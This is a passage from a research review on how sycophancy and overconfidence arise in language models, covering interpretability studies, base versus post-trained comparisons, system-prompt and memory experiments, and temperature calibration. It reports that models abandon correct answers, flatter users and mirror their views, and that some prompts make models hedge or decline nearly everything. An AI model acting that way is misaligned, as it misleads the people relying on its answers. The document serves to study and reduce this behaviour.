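If post-training created sycophancy from nothing, a base model's activations should contain no direction for it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and had the model write Alex's response. They kept the coherent, in-character responses and computed each direction by subtracting the average activations for one version of Alex from those for the other.

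For the traits as a group, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens, though the starting point differed by trait. The directions may have existed earlier, because the method needs a model that can write coherent text. They continued to change, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even so, directions from early checkpoints could steer the finished Instruct model.

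Post-training changed how strongly the model reacted to steering towards sycophancy. The effect was weaker after DPO than after SFT, and RLVR reduced it only slightly more. The Swiss model Apertus gave broadly similar results from its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, though post-training suppressed the traits less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

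The result shows that pretraining gives the model a representation of sycophancy, but not that the model acts on it. Such a representation is unsurprising, because a base model has to predict text by all kinds of people, including flatterers. The experiment uses steering to push the model toward sycophancy, and doesn't test whether a user's opinion has the same effect in an ordinary conversation.

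### Information that a network holds without using

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, show how much the information a model represents can differ from the information it uses. They studied how Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B gave in when a user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recognise when a model gave up a correct answer. A probe on Gemma's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, was right 99.6% of the time.

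Steering the residual stream along the probe's direction hardly helped. Steering attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, worked better, and a few heads in the middle of the network seemed to matter most.

| Correct answers abandoned | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
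| Random push to attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Llama, even a push in a random direction reduced capitulation, so only part of the improvement comes from the specific direction used. The selected heads attended most to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, which suggests how an objection affects the second answer.

Other attempts to find a single direction for capitulation have had limited success. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction in either model. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found none in models below 7 billion parameters, and removing the direction in larger models eliminated only about a quarter of the capitulation. These results don't contradict SmolLM3's strong response to steering, because the direction used there came from agreement with opinions,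 not from abandoned answers.

Sycophancy may also be too varied for one direction to capture. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text told the modes apart 57.8% of the time, but from the fourteenth network layer onwards the activations separated them perfectly. A direction averaged over several modes could miss the mode present in a particular conversation.

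Huang and Cai used a base model's behaviour to predict where the released model would yield. Adding the base model's activations removed a further 7% to 18% of the prediction error. But they note that being able to read information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. The released model's own DPO checkpoint was usually still a much better predictor.

### Where the user's opinion enters

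Researchers can find where a user's opinion changes the answer by reading off which option the network would choose if it stopped at each network layer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 network layers. Without an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer pulled ahead in the later network layers. When the user endorsed a wrong answer, that answer began to gain around layers 16 to 19 and was dominant from about layer 19. The correct answer never built up a strong lead, so the opinion seems to prevent the correct answer from becoming dominant rather than displace it afterward.

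Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with and without the opinion. Using the neutral prompt's activations reduced sycophancy, and the opposite swap induced it. But they made the swap at the last layer, whose output directly determines the answer, so this experiment gives little evidence of where the effect starts.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) made the swap at every network layer of the same model. Restoring the neutral activations began to bring back the correct answer at around layer 12. In a control with no opinion, they exchanged the letters of two options so that the right answer had a new letter, and the activation swap had no effect until layer 17. The network therefore registers the user's opinion several network layers before it retrieves an answer. Disabling a small set of early attention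 heads removed most of the agreement in Llama and barely affected accuracy on neutral questions, though the signal was more widely spread in Mistral and Gemma.

Eight of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same when the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had already replied. Only four were the same when the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, and some of the other six appeared to suppress the original answer. This difference gives a basis inside the network for the behavioural finding that training can change how a model responds to doubt alone while hardly affecting how it responds to a proposed alternative.

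### Whether base models already follow the user

Two papers with the same lead author reach different conclusions about which stage is responsible. The earlier one, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared base and chat models from five families. It added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is C" or examples with wrong labels. In four of the five families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested one at most 4 times for every 100 times the chat model did.

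The researchers then tested whether base models held the relevant information without acting on it. They sorted prompts by whether the chat model had given in to the cue, fed the same prompts to the base model, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. Because a model may give in more often on hard questions, such a direction could simply reflect difficulty, so they repeated the test with the cue removed.

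When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the base model's activations separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 without the cue. A direction from the chat models' own activations reached 0.83. For five other kinds of cue, the base activations averaged 0.54, barely above the 0.52 without the cue. The share of known answers that OLMo 2 abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Gupta and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning, their term for all post-training, "largely shaped" the susceptibility.

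*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in a chat template, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, most base models followed cues often. On questions that both the base and post-trained versions answered correctly in plain text, post-training significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six families. Post-training raised it in OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%, but that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text. The low counts in the earlier study therefore probably reflect the chat format as well as the training.

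The later paper also reports that, in three chat models, resetting just eight attention heads to the outputs they produce without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had switched. Restoring the base model's values for the weights that control what these heads attend to and what they pass on barely changed the chat models' behaviour, which suggests that post-training did not build the behaviour into the heads.

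A small amount of training was enough to engage these heads in a chat template. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue. In the chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples had a similar effect. Without any training, placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the rate of following cues from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. The fine-tuned models were less accurate than the full SFT model, so the comparison isn't exact.

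These experiments are better evidence of cause than a probe because they change the network or its training and observe the result. They suggest that pretraining builds much of the mechanism for following a suggestion, and that learning to act as an assistant brings it into use in chat. SFT can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic even if its examples contain no flattery. A method that scores examples one by one would miss this effect.

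Later training can make the same mechanism stronger. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue had a larger effect on the final checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 than on their DPO checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints. Each checkpoint's response to a suggested answer then moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. But the heads play only a modest role in free-form answers, so these results may not explain praise or emotional validation.

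### Confidence inside the network

The same paper looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates questions on which the model is confident from those on which it is not. The results are relevant to the concern that correcting overconfidence could make a model easier to sway. The confidence direction barely predicted whether a model would be swayed, with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The size of the model's lead for the right answer was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.69.

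Steering along that direction had no consistent effect either. In 13 settings where it changed confidence and left accuracy high, greater confidence reduced cue-following in only some. A large lead may partly reflect that the model has learned a fact well, in which case inflating its confidence would not protect against cues in the same way. Steering may also change confidence differently from training, so these results don't settle whether greater confidence reduces cue-following.

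The experiment doesn't identify which stage makes a model overconfident. The closest evidence is still Tan and colleagues' mapping from a chat model's internal state to its base model's. It suggests that, as with cue-following, the information survives post-training but the network uses it differently.

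## Experiments with system prompts, question wording and memory

If much of a chatbot's deference is a learned reaction to text in the conversation, changing that text should change the behaviour without retraining. Researchers test this by keeping the model's weights fixed and varying the user's wording, the operator's instructions or the stored notes about the user. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the new text and how training taught the model to react to it.

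### Stating a view and asking a question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared how models respond to questions and to assertions of the same claim in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started from 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question had ten matching assertions, ranging from a plain statement to "I am convinced that". Some took the opposite side, and some described what "the user" believed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two models graded every answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three related faults.

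Answers to questions scored close to zero, and the gap between questions and assertions was an estimated 24 percentage points. Scores also rose with the user's certainty. The odds of exceeding any given score were about 2.6 times as high after "I am convinced" or "the user is convinced" as after a plain statement. Writing "I" instead of "the user" raised the odds by only about a quarter. The median score was only 1 out of 15.

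One objection is that a neutral question gives the chatbot no view to agree with, so a low score is partly built into the test. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid this problem by adding a sentence that leans one way or the other to every question. They compare how often a model gives an answer when the user leans towards it and away from it:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans no})}$$

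A model that answers yes 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second has an *S* of 0.30. A score of zero means the user's lean has no effect, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from that lean.

Some of the leaning sentences were questions, such as "Isn't it certainly A?" These questions had almost no effect when Llama 4 Scout chose the better of two responses, with *S* never above 0.06. But "Consider that it's certainly A" produced an *S* of 1.83, meaning Llama chose A about 68 times as often when the user leaned towards it. Phrasing a view as a question can therefore weaken its influence, though not in every model. Gemma 3 4B still followed leaning questions on debate topics, with an *S* of up to 0.32.

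*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open models eight versions of the same social situations. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made the models side with the user more, while a request for an independent judgment tended to make them do so less. The paper also measured instability, the share of pairs of versions on which a model's verdict differed. For example, a model that sides with the user in two of the eight versions gives different verdicts on 12 of the 28 pairs, a score of 0.43. On open-ended advice, many models affirmed the user in nearly every version, so changing the wording could do little to increase affirmation.

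### Instructions against flattery

Dubois and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the effect of assertions. The simplest was an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". In another, the model restated the user's assertion as a question and then answered the question. In a third, a separate model restated the assertion and passed on only the question. The table shows their estimates converted to odds.

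| Treatment of the user's assertion | Estimate (log-odds) | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | – |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 1.9 times |
| Same model restates it as a question | 0.16 | 2.6 times |
| Separate model restates it as a question | −0.55 | 5.4 times |

Rewording the user's message worked better than the direct instruction, and worked best when the answering model never saw the user's opinion. Changing only "I" to "the user" helped less than the direct instruction. Hiding the opinion is drastic, because it is sometimes relevant. For example, a bare question about a medication would omit that the user is convinced it is harming them. Dubois and colleagues tested single exchanges on debatable topics, so they don't know whether rewording makes answers less factually accurate.

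A direct instruction can also backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić told six models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. On debate questions, this partly reduced the effect of the user's lean in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased it in Llama. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected and became more likely to disagree with the user than without the instruction. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.6, describing it in one place as partly improved and in another as over-corrected. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is also when the models were most sycophantic.

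In their study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues tried two longer system prompts, one "reflective" and one "assertive", on two small open models. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Correct answers abandoned (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, no prompt | Reflective | Assertive | Qwen2.5 7B, no prompt | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer or expresses doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
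| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 73.6 | 41.8 | 35.0 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| User argues for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

The prompts were most effective when the user only wanted a certain answer, and did little when the user argued for it, even badly. The same prompt also had very different effects in the two models. The reflective prompt cut the first rate by more than half in Llama but by only three points in Qwen.

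Resisting false claims did not reliably carry over to resisting social sycophancy. The reflective prompt cut Llama's average rate of positive feedback on users' work from 49% to 25%, but its average sycophancy rate on ELEPHANT's open-ended questions rose from 93.7% to 95.3%. An operator who tests an anti-flattery prompt only on factual questions could easily miss this.

### What the instructions cost

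Both prompts also made the small models less accurate on ordinary questions. With the reflective prompt, Llama's score fell from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA. The assertive prompt lowered Llama's scores much less, but it lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 15 points. These scores do not show whether the models knew less, hedged more or stopped giving answers in the expected form. Whatever the reason, a prompt that prevents capitulation but lowers accuracy by 20 points is a poor trade-off.

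Models, including much stronger ones, also accepted fewer useful corrections. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggestions from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. When a system prompt made a model follow users less, the model also followed trustworthy sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87).

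The models already differed in this way without any special prompt. Opus 5 accepted fewer suggestions than Sonnet 5 both from the user (21% against 78%) and from a trustworthy source (27% against 98%), so its lower rate with users doesn't by itself show that it is less sycophantic.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced unsupported answer changes by 33 points, but it also reduced corrections based on real evidence by about 50. Even before this training, four models corrected 7 to 15 points fewer of their errors when a reference note appeared as the user's own claim, so models can give too little weight to users' evidence as well as too much to their bare assertions.

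The trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving self-correction may result partly from short answers. *Room to Reconsider* found that when a model could not finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When the model had enough room to finish, the two effects could be separated, and self-correction became the larger one.

The most successful prompt in Bhalla and Gligorić's experiments also gave the models more room. It contained ten worked examples in which the model considered questions such as what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions, the prompt lowered *S* for the most certain users from 1.40 to 0.02 in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether it still changed its answers in response to real evidence, and it did. But Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected again. When users sounded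 most certain, it was more than twice as likely to say yes if they leaned towards no.

The direct instruction allowed only a one-token answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from considering the opposite view and how much from reasoning at all. Reasoning alone is probably not enough. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), Llama 2 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning accepted 75% of users' correct suggestions on questions it had first got wrong, but was poor at resisting incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to find reasons for whatever the user has said.

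### Requests to show uncertainty

Prompt experiments provide much less evidence about overconfidence. In Moon's abstention test, one added line made models decline most questions whatever the threshold, which suggests that a request for caution can produce caution on almost everything. Such needless hedging would lower the average confidence of a chatbot's answers without helping users tell good answers from bad ones.

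The ownership bias is still the clearest effect of context on confidence, but it is a matter of formatting that operators rarely control. Operators can ask for plain statements of doubt, but Dubois and colleagues and Bhalla and Gligorić scored agreement and flattery, so their results don't show whether such a request would improve calibration. A useful test would run the same questions with and without the request and compare accuracy and the confidence readers perceive in the answers.

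### What a published production prompt asks for

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its consumer apps. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, it instructs Claude to be warm but also willing to "push back and be honest". If a user seems to be losing touch with reality, Claude may validate the person's emotions but not their false beliefs. On legal and financial questions, Claude should supply facts instead of confident recommendations.

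Other lines in the prompt could work against these aims. The instruction to keep answers and caveats brief makes answers easier to read but may also make them sound surer. Claude is also discouraged from repeating the user's message, so an operator could not simply add Dubois and colleagues' one-step rewording, which begins with such a repetition. The request for warmth deserves testing too, because training a model to be warm can increase sycophancy. It is unclear whether a sentence in a system prompt has the same effect, especially next to a request for honesty.

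Software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The line about brief caveats first appeared in Fable 5.1, as did an instruction that Claude need not apologise to rude users or become submissive towards abusive ones. That instruction might also reduce capitulation.

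These published prompts are incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published prompt, the model described more instructions for memory, search and other tools. A model's account of its own prompt is imperfect evidence, but Willison concluded that Anthropic had left out crucial parts. Deleting the published text would therefore leave part of the production prompt in place.

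None of the experiments described here removed a company's production prompt and measured the change in flattery or overconfidence. The closest evidence is about other behaviour. Anthropic reported weaknesses in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of self-harm and some child-safety topics, and wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company also removed most of the instructions from its coding product's system prompt because the Fable 5 models worked better with fewer.

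Outsiders could approximate the missing experiment by sending the same test questions through Anthropic's developer interface with and without the published prompt, then deleting one instruction at a time. This would measure the effect of the published prompt, but not the effect of the hidden blocks or how the two interact.

### Conversation history and stored profiles

Most tests of sycophancy start with an empty conversation, while many real chats include earlier messages. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students spend two weeks using a chatbot for their ordinary requests. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

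The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each based on a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation.

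| | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so the 45-point rise is the combined effect of the profile and the instruction. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction matters more. Testing each alone would show whether it does.

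Long conversations increase sycophancy partly for reasons unrelated to the user. When the researchers replaced the students' chats with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophantic answers still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that eight ordinary chat turns made a base model follow misleading cues more often. Llama's results are less certain because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

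Conversation history, by contrast, increased mirroring of a user's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it improved the match by roughly a quarter to half a point when the student rated the model's inference of their politics "very accurate".

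Adding context can therefore increase agreement even if the context contains nothing about the user, whereas mirroring depends on information about the user's views. Mirroring is also less clearly a fault. Choosing a policy the user likes may be good personalisation, but a user who asks about immigration and only hears about policies they like gets a narrow view of the subject.

Commercial memory may behave differently from the simple version the researchers built, which they used because developer interfaces do not expose the real feature. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Any effect could reach many people, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, though it leaves out sensitive topics such as health and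 beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. Leaving out these topics should limit the mirroring of views, but it may do less to reduce agreement, which did not depend on how well the models understood the students' personalities.

### Whether an instruction lasts

A system prompt stays at the start of a conversation while the user's messages accumulate after it, so its influence could fade. Most of the prompt experiments used only one or two exchanges, too few to show whether this happens. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested two instructions against sycophancy over several rounds of pressure, but it repeated the instruction being tested before every follow-up message. That design can show whether repeated reminders help, but not whether an instruction given once at the start still works many messages later.

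Anthropic does not seem to rely on a single instruction either. In its production prompt, the company tells Claude to expect a reminder, attached to the user's message, that helps it follow its instructions in long conversations. How well this works against flattery is an open question. A researcher could test this by giving the instruction once, applying the same pressure after 2, 20 and 100 messages, and repeating the test with neutral chat in between to separate the instruction's weakening influence from the effect of conversation length.

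### Why training is still responsible

A 45-point effect from a memory profile doesn't rule out training as a cause, because models react differently to the same text. When Jain and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 the same conversations from students, the rate of sycophantic answers rose by 12 points in Gemini but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. Since both models received the same conversations, the difference probably comes from how the companies built and trained them, or from something the companies add behind the developer interface. Memory profiles produced a bigger difference between the models, but this is weaker evidence because each model seems to have written its own profiles.

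By the same reasoning, if a prompt makes a model less sycophantic, the model could already do better and its default behaviour was at fault. The reflective prompt worked in Llama but barely in Qwen, which also shows that an instruction's effect depends on how the model has been trained to respond to it.

The effect of a prompt therefore usually depends on how the text interacts with the weights. To separate their contributions, researchers would have to run the same prompts and profiles on checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Dubois and colleagues and Jain and colleagues tested only finished models, so operators can use their figures to predict what changing the text will do to those models, but not to identify which stage of training made them so sensitive to it.

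## Experiments with temperature and sampling

Operators can also change a chatbot's answers through the sampling temperature, without touching the weights or the text of the conversation. If a model gives one of two options a probability of *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *τ* is

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

For *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 2.5, this is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.30), or about 76%, so the same option is still ahead.

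A researcher can apply this formula after the model has answered, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 76% and leaves the answer unchanged. An operator who sets the sampling temperature to 2.5 also changes the answers, because the model now gives the less likely option 24% of the time instead of 5%. Confidence stated in words is also sampled text, so a higher temperature can make the stated figure vary more between replies, but it doesn't correct "95%" to "76%".

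### Repairing calibration after training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model and found that the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected its calibration on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had made the model's probabilities more extreme in a fairly uniform way. The researchers also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

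Researchers usually choose the temperature by testing the model on questions with known answers. For Gemma 3 12B, Kumaran and colleagues arrived at 3.3 on two-option questions about latitude, which would lower a confidence of 95% to 71%. But known answers can be hard to collect in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the same questions.

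Matching the two models on every question overshoots, because they sometimes prefer different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives "Rome" 95% and the base model gives it 40%. No temperature can bring Rome below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes both cities equally likely. Questions like this push the temperature up and leave the model underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. (They state the infinite-temperature result for any number of options, but with more than two it doesn't always hold.)

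The table shows average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects, with a separate temperature for each subject.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | Temperature set from the base model | Temperature set from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The base model can come from another company. Using Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

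Luo and colleagues also used the same medical questions to correct the temperature of three successive checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The correction reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for the SFT checkpoint, from 0.251 to 0.054 for DPO and from 0.252 to 0.060 for RLVR. DPO had added about 10 points of error, nearly all of which disappeared once the probabilities were less extreme. Part of the harm post-training does to calibration is therefore a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, which anyone who can read them can undo without retraining the model.

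However, a successful fix doesn't always show which layer caused the problem. Tan and colleagues report that a temperature set from known answers lowered OLMo 2's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.440 to 0.074. Using the base model's probabilities lowered it only to 0.230, so the temperature also removed overconfidence that was already in the base model.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling keeps confidences in the same order (exactly so with two options), so a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones will remain so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged. A drop in AUROC after post-training is therefore a different kind of damage from sharpening.

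A single temperature also can't suit every token if post-training sharpened some more than others. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). This method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, so the sharpening that RLHF causes is not fully uniform.

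*DiCal* (2026) distinguishes between how post-training changes a base model's final probabilities and how it changes the computations that produce them. The method takes both into account but produces a single temperature, which can compensate for changes inside the network without reversing them.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that a higher temperature cannot restore calibration when a model puts almost all its probability on one answer. This is a prediction, since the researchers decided against a full sweep of temperatures, which would have required 685,000 new answers for each one.

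Temperature also has little effect on tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models set to their maximum temperature still produced phrases of certainty more often than hedges. The paper also reports that an open reward model scored hedged answers much lower than plain ones, so preference tuning is a likely source of this tendency. Even if an operator completely corrected a chatbot's probabilities, its users would still read the same assertive prose.

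### Temperature sweeps on finished models

Sampling temperature barely affects stated confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They asked it 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%, although its answers to the same question became less consistent. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that its evaluations of stated confidence were stable across temperatures.

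There is less evidence on sycophancy, and most of it also shows no effect. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. They counted how often the chatbot ended up asserting the user's false claim as its own. They repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 100 questions at four temperatures.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
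|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim asserted within 5 turns | 51% | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| False claim asserted within 25 turns | 91% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

With 100 questions, each five-turn figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result at temperature 0 is still informative because the model always picks its most likely token at that setting, so random sampling can't explain why it gives in.

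*Beacon* (2025) asked three models to choose the better of two replies, one of them sycophantic, on 75 prompts. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 1, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B each made one more mistake, and Mixtral made no more. At 2.0, Gemma's accuracy fell from 92% to 19%, which looks like a dramatic rise in sycophancy. But random choices would have scored about 50%. The paper attributes the drop to incoherent replies that didn't contain the required letter. (Its text says GPT-4o also fell well below 50%, but its table gives 81%.)

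These are small tests, and *Beacon* measures how models judge other replies, not how they write their own. Neither study varied top-*p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Operators may not be able to change the temperature anyway. Tang and colleagues left it unset for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra because the models' extended reasoning doesn't support it.

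Post-training itself may explain why these sweeps find so little. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of plausible next tokens, which it calls the branching factor:

$$\mathrm{BF} = e^{H}$$

Here *H* is the average entropy per token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. An even split between two tokens gives a branching factor of 2, and a 95–5 split gives 1.22. Post-trained models have much lower branching factors than base models, so raising the temperature brings out few alternatives. On science and maths questions from MMLU, changing the sampling settings typically altered post-trained models' performance by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base models. The effect of the sampling layer therefore depends on earlier training. Measuring sycophancy in base and post-trained checkpoints across a range of sampling settings would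 show whether its effect on deference also depends on training.

The temperature of the judge model, which grades the answers, can also affect the results. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The ranking of the responses stayed about equally accurate, so noise in the scores is a bigger problem for individual scores than for averages over many responses.

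### Agreement among repeated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. This measure doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it depends heavily on the sampling temperature. If a model assigns 95% probability to one of two options, it will choose that option in about 95% of samples at temperature 1, 76% at 2.5 and 100% at 0.

In Sarfati and colleagues' sweep, average agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose, while accuracy stayed near 37%. Used as a measure of confidence, agreement would have been 29 points too high at the lowest temperature and 7 points too low at the highest. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tested models that compare pairs of answers, found the lowest ECE at a temperature of about 0.7 for most models and the highest at 0. Confidence measured by agreement was too high for the Llama models and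 too low for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so no single temperature is likely to suit every model.

Agreement between samples also fails to indicate correctness when a model keeps making the same mistake. In Tan and colleagues' 15 comparisons, semantic entropy had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than average token probability in 9, but a lower ECE than stated confidence in only 4. Its ECE ranged from 0.19 to 0.52, so repeated sampling does not reliably correct the overconfidence of post-trained models. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

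### Reasoning before the answer

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let the operator limit its length. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether more reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models' stated confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on. It also tested removing parts of the reasoning and found that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed most. Models without reasoning training improved similarly when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

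Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave models statements from the UN climate panel's reports and asked how confident the panel's experts had been in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the experts' confidence more as its reasoning budget grew. But judging experts' confidence is a different skill from judging whether its own answer is right, so the model could do the first badly and still be well calibrated about its answers to other questions.

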